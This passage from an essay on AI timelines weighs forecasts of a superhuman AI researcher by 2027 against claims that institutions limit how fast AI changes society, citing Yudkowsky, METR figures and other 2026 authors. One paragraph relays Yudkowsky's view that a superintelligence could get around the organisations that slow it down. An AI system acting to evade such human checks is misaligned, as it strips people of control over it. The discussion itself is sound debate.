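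He is right that thinking can't replace observation, but intelligence can reduce the number of slow experiments. Suppose one promising compound in ten works, and researchers can afford only one ten-year trial at a time. They would need ten trials on average, which would take a century. If a better understanding of ageing raised the chance of success to one in two, they would need two trials on average, or 20 years, even though each trial would take as long as before. If researchers had enough money to run the trials at the same time, better choices would reduce the cost and the number of patients needed more than the time.

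They might also find a blood test that predicts after one year what the drug will do in ten. But they would first have to show that its predictions are accurate. They might be able to do this immediately with old blood samples, but without any they might have to wait ten years.

AI research falls between the proof and the drug, because it needs both ideas and experiments on computers. Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but had no faster computers, progress might speed up by a factor of 50, since they would choose smaller and quicker experiments. In a simple model where each hour goes either to thinking or to waiting, a 50-fold speedup requires that thinking originally took up 98% of the time. If it took up half, the work would go less than twice as fast, however quickly the researchers thought.

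### Two forecasts

On 10 November 2026, two groups published views on how soon AI will change the world. Neither view depends on whether a universal solver exists.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They mean the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

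Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR thinks that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it did historically, though it would not be surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of reaching that speed-up by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. Several simpler extrapolations now point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but these methods aren't fully independent.

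Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to transform society, but argue that the pace will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. According to Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, their example is medicine, where AI may find drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether people could redesign the trials so that patients benefit sooner.

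The two forecasts are partly about different things. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that people often make together: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives. Lifland and colleagues' dates concern the first two claims, while Kapoor and colleagues mainly dispute the third. A superhuman AI researcher could therefore arrive in 2027 and hospitals could still take another decade to change.

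They would disagree more directly if a superintelligence could get around the organisations that slow it down. Yudkowsky expects that it could. He points out that the world economy kept growing because people found ways around one shortage after another, and suggests that an AI able to design its own proteins might need little from the existing economy. But even such an AI could build and test things only as fast as physical processes allow.

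The first two claims could also fail because of delays within AI research. Genewein and colleagues describe a race between AI's growing contribution to research and the growing difficulty of each new advance. Suppose research effort increases by 50% a year. The pace of progress doubles in ten years if the effort needed for each advance grows by 40% a year, but falls by almost half if it grows by 60%. A difference this small is hard to measure early in the process, and a forecast for 2027 depends on it.
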